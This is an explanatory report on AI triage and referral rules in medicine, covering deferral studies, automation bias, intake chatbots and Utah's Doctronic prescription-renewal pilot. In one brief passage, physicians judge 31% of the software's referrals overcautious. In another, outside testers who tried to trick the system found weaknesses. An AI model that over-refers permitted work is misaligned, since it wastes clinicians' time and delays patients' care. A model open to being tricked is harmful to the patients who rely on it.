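| | Software alone | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 96.0% |
| Glaucoma cases missed | 9 of 133 | 15 of 133 |
| False alarms | 211 of 766 | 21 of 766 |

Accuracy rose by 20 points, but the system missed more disease, with sensitivity falling from 93.2% to 88.7%. The software alone had missed only nine cases, so in at least six of the router's 15 misses, the software was right and the expert was wrong. Referral lets a clinician correct the software's mistakes, but the clinician can also overrule a correct diagnosis of disease.

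Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The router avoided 190 false alarms but added six misses, or about 32 fewer false alarms per extra miss. If a miss is 32 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio implied by NICE's cancer threshold, the benefit and harm almost cancel out, before counting the experts' time. Zhan reports that the clinical cost fell by more than 80%, but the published figures fit a penalty of 2 for a miss and 1.5 for a false alarm. These penalties make missing glaucoma only a third worse than a false alarm, which seems far too low for a disease that can cause blindness.

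The experts' performance is also partly guesswork. The photographs came from three collections, and only one included diagnostic decisions by ophthalmologists. In another, experts had outlined parts of the optic nerve without giving a diagnosis, and the last had no expert decisions, so Zhan used substitute labels. The software did worst on the collection without expert decisions, where it was right 49% of the time. When the router deferred 80% of those photographs, accuracy rose to 93%, so the most impressive improvement depended on substitute labels instead of real expert decisions.

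In the collection with real decisions, accuracy rose from 73% to 96%, but missed cases also rose, from four to eight out of 51.

The demand for clinicians can also change substantially when software moves to a new place. The router deferred 25% of photographs from the collection used to train the software, 49% from the second collection and 80% from the third. An operator who hired enough clinicians for the original clinic would have less than a third of the number needed at the last one.

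When Zhan capped deferrals, most of the benefit came from the earliest ones. Deferring about 20% of photographs gave an average accuracy of 89.7%, and deferring 34% gave 94.2%. Going up to 48% added only another half a point. (These are averages over ten training runs. The design behind the 96.0% result averaged 94.7% over ten runs, with a sensitivity of 85.1%, so the headline figures are probably somewhat lucky.)

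### AUC and the choice of threshold

Studies of emergency triage often report the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC therefore does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the same ranking score that researchers used for probes, and here it measures the chance that a model ranks a random seriously ill patient above a random patient who is not seriously ill.

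Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital tools in triage. Four of them tested how well a model predicted critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients, and their pooled AUC was 0.874. In a new hospital, the AUC could plausibly be between 0.80 and 0.92. Four studies compared AI directly with conventional triage, and the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

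So AI probably ranks emergency patients better than conventional triage does. But two models with the same AUC can behave very differently once an operator has to choose a threshold. The simplest case is a model that sorts patients into only two groups, high-risk and low-risk. Its AUC is then

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

The table compares two invented models of this kind, both with an AUC of 0.874, on the 10,000 people in the earlier example, 200 of whom are seriously ill.

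| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Serious cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 94.8% | 40 | 510 |
| Model B | 98% | 76.8% | 4 | 2,274 |

Model B finds 36 additional serious cases but raises 1,764 more false alarms than Model A, or 49 for each additional case. Model B is therefore the better choice for a service that considers a missed referral 99 times as bad as an unneeded one, but Model A is better if the ratio is 32. The AUC can't be used to choose between them because it doesn't account for how bad each type of error is.

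A model that produces a range of scores has many possible thresholds, but the same problem remains. Its AUC averages over all of them, including thresholds no service would use, such as one that refers 90% of patients. The AUC also doesn't show whether the model is calibrated. Ashour and El-Banna found that many studies poorly reported calibration and results at specific thresholds.

Using a model rather than observed outcomes, the review also estimates that AI triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. That is about one to ten extra false alarms for each additional critical illness found, depending on how the ranges pair up, which would be worthwhile. However, the model assumes both the thresholds and the rate of critical illness, and different assumptions would change the estimates.

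### Real virtual visits

Virtual clinics are closer than emergency departments to the setting in which a router would work, because patients describe their problems through an app rather than in person. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai and the company K Health.

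Patients answered an average of 25 questions in five minutes. The AI combined the answers with the patient's record and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then held a video visit and made the final decision. Expert physicians later graded the AI's suggestions and the treating physician's decisions.

| Grade | AI's suggestions | Physician's decisions |
|---|---|---|
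| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The harmful grade is the most relevant to routing, since the researchers' example of it is failing to send an apparently urgent case to the emergency department. The percentages correspond to about 13 and 21 visits, too few to be confident that the AI was safer.

Most of the AI's advantage came from patients with urinary symptoms, for whom graders preferred the AI in 41% of visits and the physician in 9%. Among the other patients, the study's counts show that graders preferred the AI in about 16% of visits and the physician in about 12%. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) explains that the AI was especially good at spotting urinary infections that might resist antibiotics and suggesting a culture before treatment.

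Physicians were better at getting a fuller history and adapting to it. In The Jerusalem Post, Zeltzer gave the example of a patient with COVID-19 who reports shortness of breath. A physician may recognize that it is only mild congestion, while an AI that has only the patient's answers to set questions may treat it as an emergency. The software did well when the important information was already in the answers or the record, which suggests another reason to compare software and clinicians by type of case.

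The graders had reasons to favour the AI. They knew which recommendations came from it, K Health funded the study, and some of the company's employees took part in the grading. The top grade also required following guidelines, and the developers had built guideline rules into the AI. But the physicians could scroll down to read the AI's suggestions, and any good advice they copied would have made their recommendations look more like the AI's.

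The AI combined several machine-learning models trained on telehealth records. It was not an LLM, so the grades are only indirect evidence about a chatbot.

The study also left out the cases that are hardest to route. When the AI estimated a middling chance that a patient needed the emergency department, it suggested considering a visit there and withheld all other advice. The researchers excluded all 133 visits in which this happened, or 21% of the 639 eligible visits with complete records. The clinic's software was deferring on uncertain acuity rather than complexity, which is sensible, but the grades don't measure how the AI or the physicians did with those patients. The grades also don't cover patients with chest pain, stomach pain or sore calves, because the study included only types of symptom on which the AI was already known to be accurate.

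*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care encounters. The clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2% of them and at the top of the list in 60.9%. These percentages measure how often the clinician and the AI agreed rather than how often the AI was right, because clinicians had access to the list before they decided, and a clinician who accepted a wrong suggestion would be recorded as agreeing.

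### Patients whose outcome nobody recorded

Records of ordinary care often contain a reliable diagnosis only for the patients whom a doctor referred or tested. Comparing software with doctors on those records can therefore give badly misleading results.

Suppose 1,000 people contact a service about a sore calf and 50 of them have a clot. Doctors send 200 for a scan, including 40 of the 50. Of the ten clots they miss, four appear in the hospital's records later. The other six never do, perhaps because the patient goes to a different hospital or the clot dissolves. The records then contain 44 clots, so the doctors appear to have found 91% of the clots (40 of 44) when they actually found 80% (40 of 50).

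A developer now tests software on the 200 people who had a scan, because only their results are certain. The software flags 36 of the 40 clots, so its sensitivity appears to be 90%. If it flags only three of the ten clots that the doctors missed, it has found 39 of the 50 clots, and its true sensitivity is 78%. Such a low rate among the missed clots is quite likely, because a clot that seems harmless to a doctor will often seem harmless in a written message too.

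The bias can also work against the software. Suppose it flags eight of the ten missed clots, and so does better than the doctors. If the developer assumes that everyone without a recorded clot is healthy, up to six of those correct flags will count as false alarms. Software trained on the same assumption would learn not to flag such patients.

This problem is most serious for cleared cases, because doctors seldom test people who seem well enough for an automated pathway. The comparisons in *Science* had diagnoses to check answers against because they used patients whom hospitals had already investigated, so they cannot show what happens to people who would have stayed at home. Zeltzer and colleagues used graders' opinions instead of outcomes, and a grader reading a transcript cannot know whether the patient was in hospital two days later.

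One remedy is to follow every patient for long enough. The English study of alarm symptoms counted cancers over the next year, whether or not the GP had made an urgent referral. This works well for cancer, which usually becomes apparent eventually, but less well for a clot that dissolves.

Records from doctors who refer readily can also supply some of the missing outcomes. In the 2023 Norwegian study, the highest-referring group sent 149 patients per 1,000 to hospital, and 7.8 of them had one of the four critical conditions. A developer could have software choose 94 of those 149, matching the medium-low group's referral rate. Choosing at random would keep about 4.9 of the 7.8 critical cases. The medium-low group's 94 referrals included 5.5 critical cases, so software that kept more than 5.5 would look better than those doctors, provided the two groups had similar patients.

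The comparison would still favour the software slightly, because a doctor had already examined the patients and ruled out most of those who were well. It would also leave out patients whom even the doctors who refer most sent home. These patients are most of the people an automated pathway would keep, and only a random audit of cleared cases would cover them.

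## Experiments with patients and clinicians

When researchers test a router on recorded cases, they combine answers that software and clinicians gave separately. They assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as if no AI were involved, and that a patient would give the software all the facts in the record. Experiments with people cast doubt on both assumptions.

### How clinicians respond to a deferral

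*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the first assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes have different treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required three decisions.

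Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and the other 134 to use a version that replaced potentially harmful scores with the message "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong score. They also withheld a few correct scores (about 11% of all those withheld) because no real system would choose perfectly.

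The table covers only decisions for which this method would withhold a score. It shows missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unneeded treatments as a share of those they did not need.

| | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

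Deferring removed almost all of the increase in unneeded treatments but none of the increase in missed ones, which were as common after a deferral as after a misleading score. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

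This affects the learning-to-defer rule, which uses the clinician's expected loss. Suppose that half of these patients need a treatment, and that a missed treatment does 10 units of harm and an unneeded one does 1. The clinician's expected loss is then about 1.75 units without AI and 2.3 after a deferral. If the software's expected loss is 2, a developer who measured clinicians only without AI would defer these cases and make the average patient worse off.

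The researchers suggest two explanations, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the AI found nothing, although everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this. Or the causes with visible scores may come to mind more easily, so that a clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia thinks less about heart failure.

Experience with clinical decision support tools may limit the increase in missed treatments after an AI defers a case. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was 2 points higher. The experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Having more physicians probably doesn't explain the difference, because the rate rose by 11 points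 among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

The clinicians were answering an online survey, so they may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. The AI also withheld only some of its scores for a case, whereas a router hands over the whole case. If the visible scores caused the problem, handing over the case without any scores might avoid it.

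### Showing the AI's guess on a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested deferral of whole cases on a very different task, judging whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the 198 participants learned this for only half of them. They also saw the AI's guess for half of the photographs in each group.

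Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information from the AI and 61.9% of the time when told only that it had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder on pictures they expected to be difficult. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the deferral message.

When participants saw only the AI's guess, a correct guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. At those rates, showing the guess would help if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred cases. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was right half the time.

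A medical router's guesses could easily be correct more than 63% of the time and still do harm. If it refers every patient with a sore calf and at least a 2.5% risk of a clot, most of them will have a strain, so "probably a strain" will usually be correct. But that guess would mislead the doctor about the patients who do have a clot, and the referrals are meant to find those patients.

### Automation bias

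Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

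Physicians with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six written cases, and those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not.

Showing the model's reasoning does not reliably fix the problem either. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they read a biased response, and reading the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

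Warning physicians about a specific answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases, three with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendation. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on ratings from three LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show which part of the warning helped. The traffic light can catch only errors that the rating models detect, and planted errors may be easier to detect than a model's own.

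When an AI defers on some cases, it may also change how people treat its advice on the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes abstained. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they got, and tended to make others less likely to. The AI abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so better advice cannot explain the result. If the same happens in medicine, a router that sometimes declines to answer could increase doctors' trust but reduce patients' trust.

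### Information lost between patient and model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios in which they had to imagine being ill. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search and trusted websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

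| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the level of care no better than the control group, and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with participants, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

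The second loss was larger. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so these answers can have included at most about half of the models' useful suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 39% of these were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

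The models were sometimes at fault too. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

For routing, the level of care matters more than the name of the condition. Models and users differed by only about 12 percentage points in how often they chose the right level. Even if they had communicated perfectly, the models would have chosen the wrong level 44% of the time. Participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

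The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. But developers cannot answer these questions by testing with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results for each scenario did not predict which scenarios real people found hard.

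A router can avoid much of the second loss by booking the appointment itself instead of advising the patient to do so. The first loss is harder to avoid, because the system cannot act on a flight that the man with the sore calf never mentions, but better questions may help. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) cites a study of 224 patients in which family doctors asked about further concerns. When doctors asked whether there was "something else", fewer concerns went unaddressed than in their earlier visits, and visits took no longer.

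Preparing patients could also help. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, 2,113 people in China consulted a chatbot. Those assigned to take a short e-learning course beforehand scored higher on health awareness (2.95 against 2.34). The trial does not show whether they also gave the chatbot better information.

### Trials of intake assistants

The largest trial of an LLM that prepares referrals took place at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for the specialist with suggested diagnoses and tests. The 2,069 patients they analysed had been randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

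| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's reading time | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of care coordination (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Counting reading time, PreA saved the specialist about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%, but patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. The reading time for PreA includes patients who had help from staff, which made no significant difference to the results.

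The improvement in care coordination is less impressive than it looks, because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any history would have been more useful. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings.

Participating doctors saw 15% more patients per shift than similar doctors outside the trial, although the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to the two groups. The same increase would raise the 2,500 monthly appointments in the earlier example to about 2,900, which would allow a lower referral threshold. Clinics where consultations last much longer than four minutes may not see the same increase.

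Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that specialists were copying the AI. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. This is evidence against a large change in how doctors worked, but the classifier would not detect a few cases in which a doctor followed a wrong suggestion. The trial did not test whether patients got the right diagnosis more often.

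*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE, a Google system that interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The patients' doctors then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses.

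Doctors returned surveys for 60 patients, and in 16 of them the doctor reported having had no chance to look at the material beforehand. Research staff had to email the material, so more doctors might see it in time if the system were built into the medical record. In the other 44 surveys, doctors found the material helpful 75% of the time and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did 57% of the time. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether those changes were improvements.

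Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments, but all had booked before they talked to AMIE, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a patient who only wanted advice on stretches would go to a doctor because software told him to. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a more relevant study, in which Cotte and colleagues tracked what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom checker and what care they got. They found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care, which is more encouraging than Bean and colleagues' results with general chatbots.

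### What a handover should contain

Sorin and Klang recommend a short summary that begins with the patient's main problem, its timing and any recent change, and keeps background information separate. The summary should list unanswered questions, and should say that a patient denied a symptom only if the patient did so. It should also preserve the patient's meaning, so "I think this is anxiety" must not become "symptoms caused by anxiety". Patients should be able to correct the summary, but staff should be told about an urgent symptom before the interview ends.

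These proposals have not been tested, but there is good reason to check summaries. Sorin and Klang cite a study in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department notes and left out clinically relevant information in 47% of them.

Whether to include the AI's diagnosis is a harder question. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 listed its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with a customised GPT, clinicians who used the AI as a first opinion scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance.

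That trial supports showing AI opinions in general, but a referred case is one that the system has decided not to handle alone. For such cases, the wildlife experiment is a reason to hold the guess back, and asking the doctor for a first opinion before revealing it seems a sensible compromise. The handover for the man with the sore calf might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for referral | Possible clot: pain in one calf since a long flight |
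| Patient's request | Stretches to ease the pain |
| Still unknown | No examination of the leg; no answer about breathlessness or earlier clots |
| AI's diagnosis | Hidden until the doctor records a first opinion |

Giving the reason for referral inevitably reveals some of the AI's opinion, because the reason mentions a clot. But it directs the doctor's attention to the danger, whereas "92% likely to be a strain" directs it away. Listing what is still unknown might also stop the doctor from taking a deferral as reassurance, as some clinicians may have done in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has yet tested this format against a plain referral.

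### Testing the rule with the people who use it

A router's sensitivity on complete written cases can be much higher than the share of seriously ill patients it helps. Suppose a router has 90% sensitivity on complete cases, but 50 of the 200 seriously ill patients in the earlier example leave out an important detail, and the router refers only half of those 50. These figures and the other percentages in the table are invented.

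| Step | Serious cases left |
|---|---|
| All serious cases | 200 |
| Router refers 90% of the 150 complete descriptions and 50% of the 50 incomplete ones | 160 |
| 90% of referred patients see a doctor | 144 |
| Doctors recognise 85% of the serious cases they see | 122 |

The system has helped 61% of the seriously ill patients. Raising the router's sensitivity on complete descriptions to 95% would help about six more, but in the earlier example a change of that size led to 1,480 extra referrals. Booking appointments so that every referred patient attends would help about 14 more without any extra referrals, and so would improving the handover enough to raise doctors' recognition rate to 95%.

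To find out which step loses the most patients, an operator has to test the rule with real patients and clinicians. A trial could randomly assign patients to different referral messages and doctors to different handovers, and include doctors who are new to AI. The main outcome should be the share of all seriously ill patients whose illness a clinician recognises in time, so the researchers would also have to follow up patients the system never referred.

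## Systems in use and their referral rules

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors check its decisions at first, and the software is meant to work mostly alone later. The state limited the task in advance to renewals of listed drugs and did not have the software score the complexity of each case.

### What Doctronic may renew

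Utah runs a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme that suspends some state rules so that companies can test new technology. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both parties signed, although it is titled a draft. Doctronic's software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

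The list's 192 entries range from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that a narrow permission can quickly widen.

To renew a prescription, a patient must live in Utah, prove her identity and send a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over. If it cannot read the label or match the name, it displays an apology and an email address for technical support. The patient then gets neither a renewal nor a referral, and if she is running out of heart tablets, she could be worse off than if a physician had received her request.

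Next comes an assessment in eight parts:

- the drug, its dose and how the patient takes it
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- side effects
- interactions with other drugs and supplements
- recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug requires
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The software must refer a request to a physician if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. It must also refer cases whose clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not specify the thresholds or define complexity. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can too, because every renewal they receive is labeled as AI-generated.

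Limiting the task to prescription renewals excludes the man with the sore calf, who has none to renew. He could still ask about stretches on Doctronic's free chatbot, which the agreement does not cover. The renewal patient easily qualifies because her metformin for diabetes and her spironolactone and sacubitril-valsartan for her heart are all on the list, although each can be risky when the kidneys are failing.

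As in the earlier learning-to-defer example, her safety depends on what data the software has access to, especially her recent kidney tests. Doctronic's assessment covers whether she has had her tests, which is less useful than knowing the results. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

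In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements on records and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

There is a good argument for the pilot as well. In its proposal, Doctronic notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An unneeded referral for a renewal takes up a clinician's time and can also harm the patient, who may stop taking a drug she needs if she waits too long. This added harm raises C in the threshold formula, which justifies a somewhat higher threshold than for a new symptom.

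### The stages of review and the early results

Under the agreement, licensed physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic describes the first two limits as applying to each group of medicines. The drug list has nine groups, so on that reading physicians would review up to 2,250 requests in advance, and drugs that few people take could stay under full review for a long time.

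The automated pathway has had little testing. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The state's early figures come from that supervised stage. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of those referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. The table converts these percentages into cases.

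| Per 100 requests | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| Software referred the case | 9 | 19 |

If the physicians were right, the software had a specificity of about 88% and a sensitivity of about 75%, so it would have let through a quarter of the requests that needed a closer look. It made about four unneeded referrals for every three it missed. That is not very cautious if a missed referral is much worse than an unneeded one, although Utah officials described the system as overcautious and welcomed that.

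Some of the misses may be trivial. A physician who wants a blood test before renewing a drug will often find that the result is normal. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, so another physician might have approved some of the same requests. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because doctors who disagree about borderline requests may still agree about the dangerous ones.

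High agreement is also easy to achieve. Physicians thought about 74% of requests could go ahead, so software that approved every request would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. Doctronic's software agreed with them in about 85% of cases.

Later figures, for January to September, come from an investigation published by KUER, a Utah public radio station, and cited by Nonalgorithmic. It found that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. The figures do not separate the requests that went to physicians from those where patients gave up or failed the identity check. Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI in each case. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed requests.

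Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. This may be consistent with the state's early figures if the software has improved or the company counts agreement differently. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state, which is better than relying on the company's own physicians, but a reviewer who sees only what the software collected cannot tell whether a patient left something out.

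### The medical board's call for a halt

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

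State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the standard of care. They invited the board to help assess the data and noted that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

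The officials have answered the board's concern about patients in April, but not the concern about what happens when physicians stop checking each request, which is the purpose of the pilot. To address that, the state needs a standard the software must meet before it moves to the next stage. The agreement lists measures, such as how often the software agrees with physicians, but sets no pass marks.

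Reports to the state described no serious incidents in the first three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, though officials judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. Officials also acknowledged that they did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

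Doctors outside Utah were also worried, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The autumn expansion

In October, Utah approved three more pilots. These could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), August AI will authorise routine refills, Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health's software will go further than Doctronic by issuing first prescriptions, for acne creams and gels.

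Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

The clearest referral rules come from an earlier pilot, in which Legion Health's software renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the reasons for sending a patient straight to a clinician: suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, and a request for a human. These fixed danger-sign rules don't require an estimate of complexity.

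| Pilot | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% a month |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000, over 99% required | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 500, daily | Weekly sample |

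Legion's software had to match physicians' decisions on at least 246 of its first 250 requests, or 98.4%. Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% on recommended renewals would have failed that test.

Nolla has the shortest period of advance review, even though it handles first prescriptions, which involve a diagnosis, while renewals usually do not. The short period is partly justified because the software covers only treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne and chooses from pre-approved options, so most mistakes should do little harm. The worst routing error would be to treat a skin cancer as acne, and reviewing 100 acne patients would be unlikely to show how often that happens.

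### How little zero failures can prove

Google's AMIE had closer supervision in its Boston clinic study than any of the Utah pilots will eventually have. A physician watched each conversation and was to step in if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed, was at risk of clinical harm, or wanted to stop. Brodeur and colleagues reported that no conversation was stopped for safety reasons. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but considered the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

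Zero stops among the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor sounds like strong evidence of safety, but it is compatible with a fairly high rate of danger. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events in n patients is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no safety stops in 98 patients, the upper limit on the rate of stops is 3.0%. A system that needed a safety stop in one of every 34 conversations would still have none in 98 patients about 5% of the time.

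| Cases checked, with no failures | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 98 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

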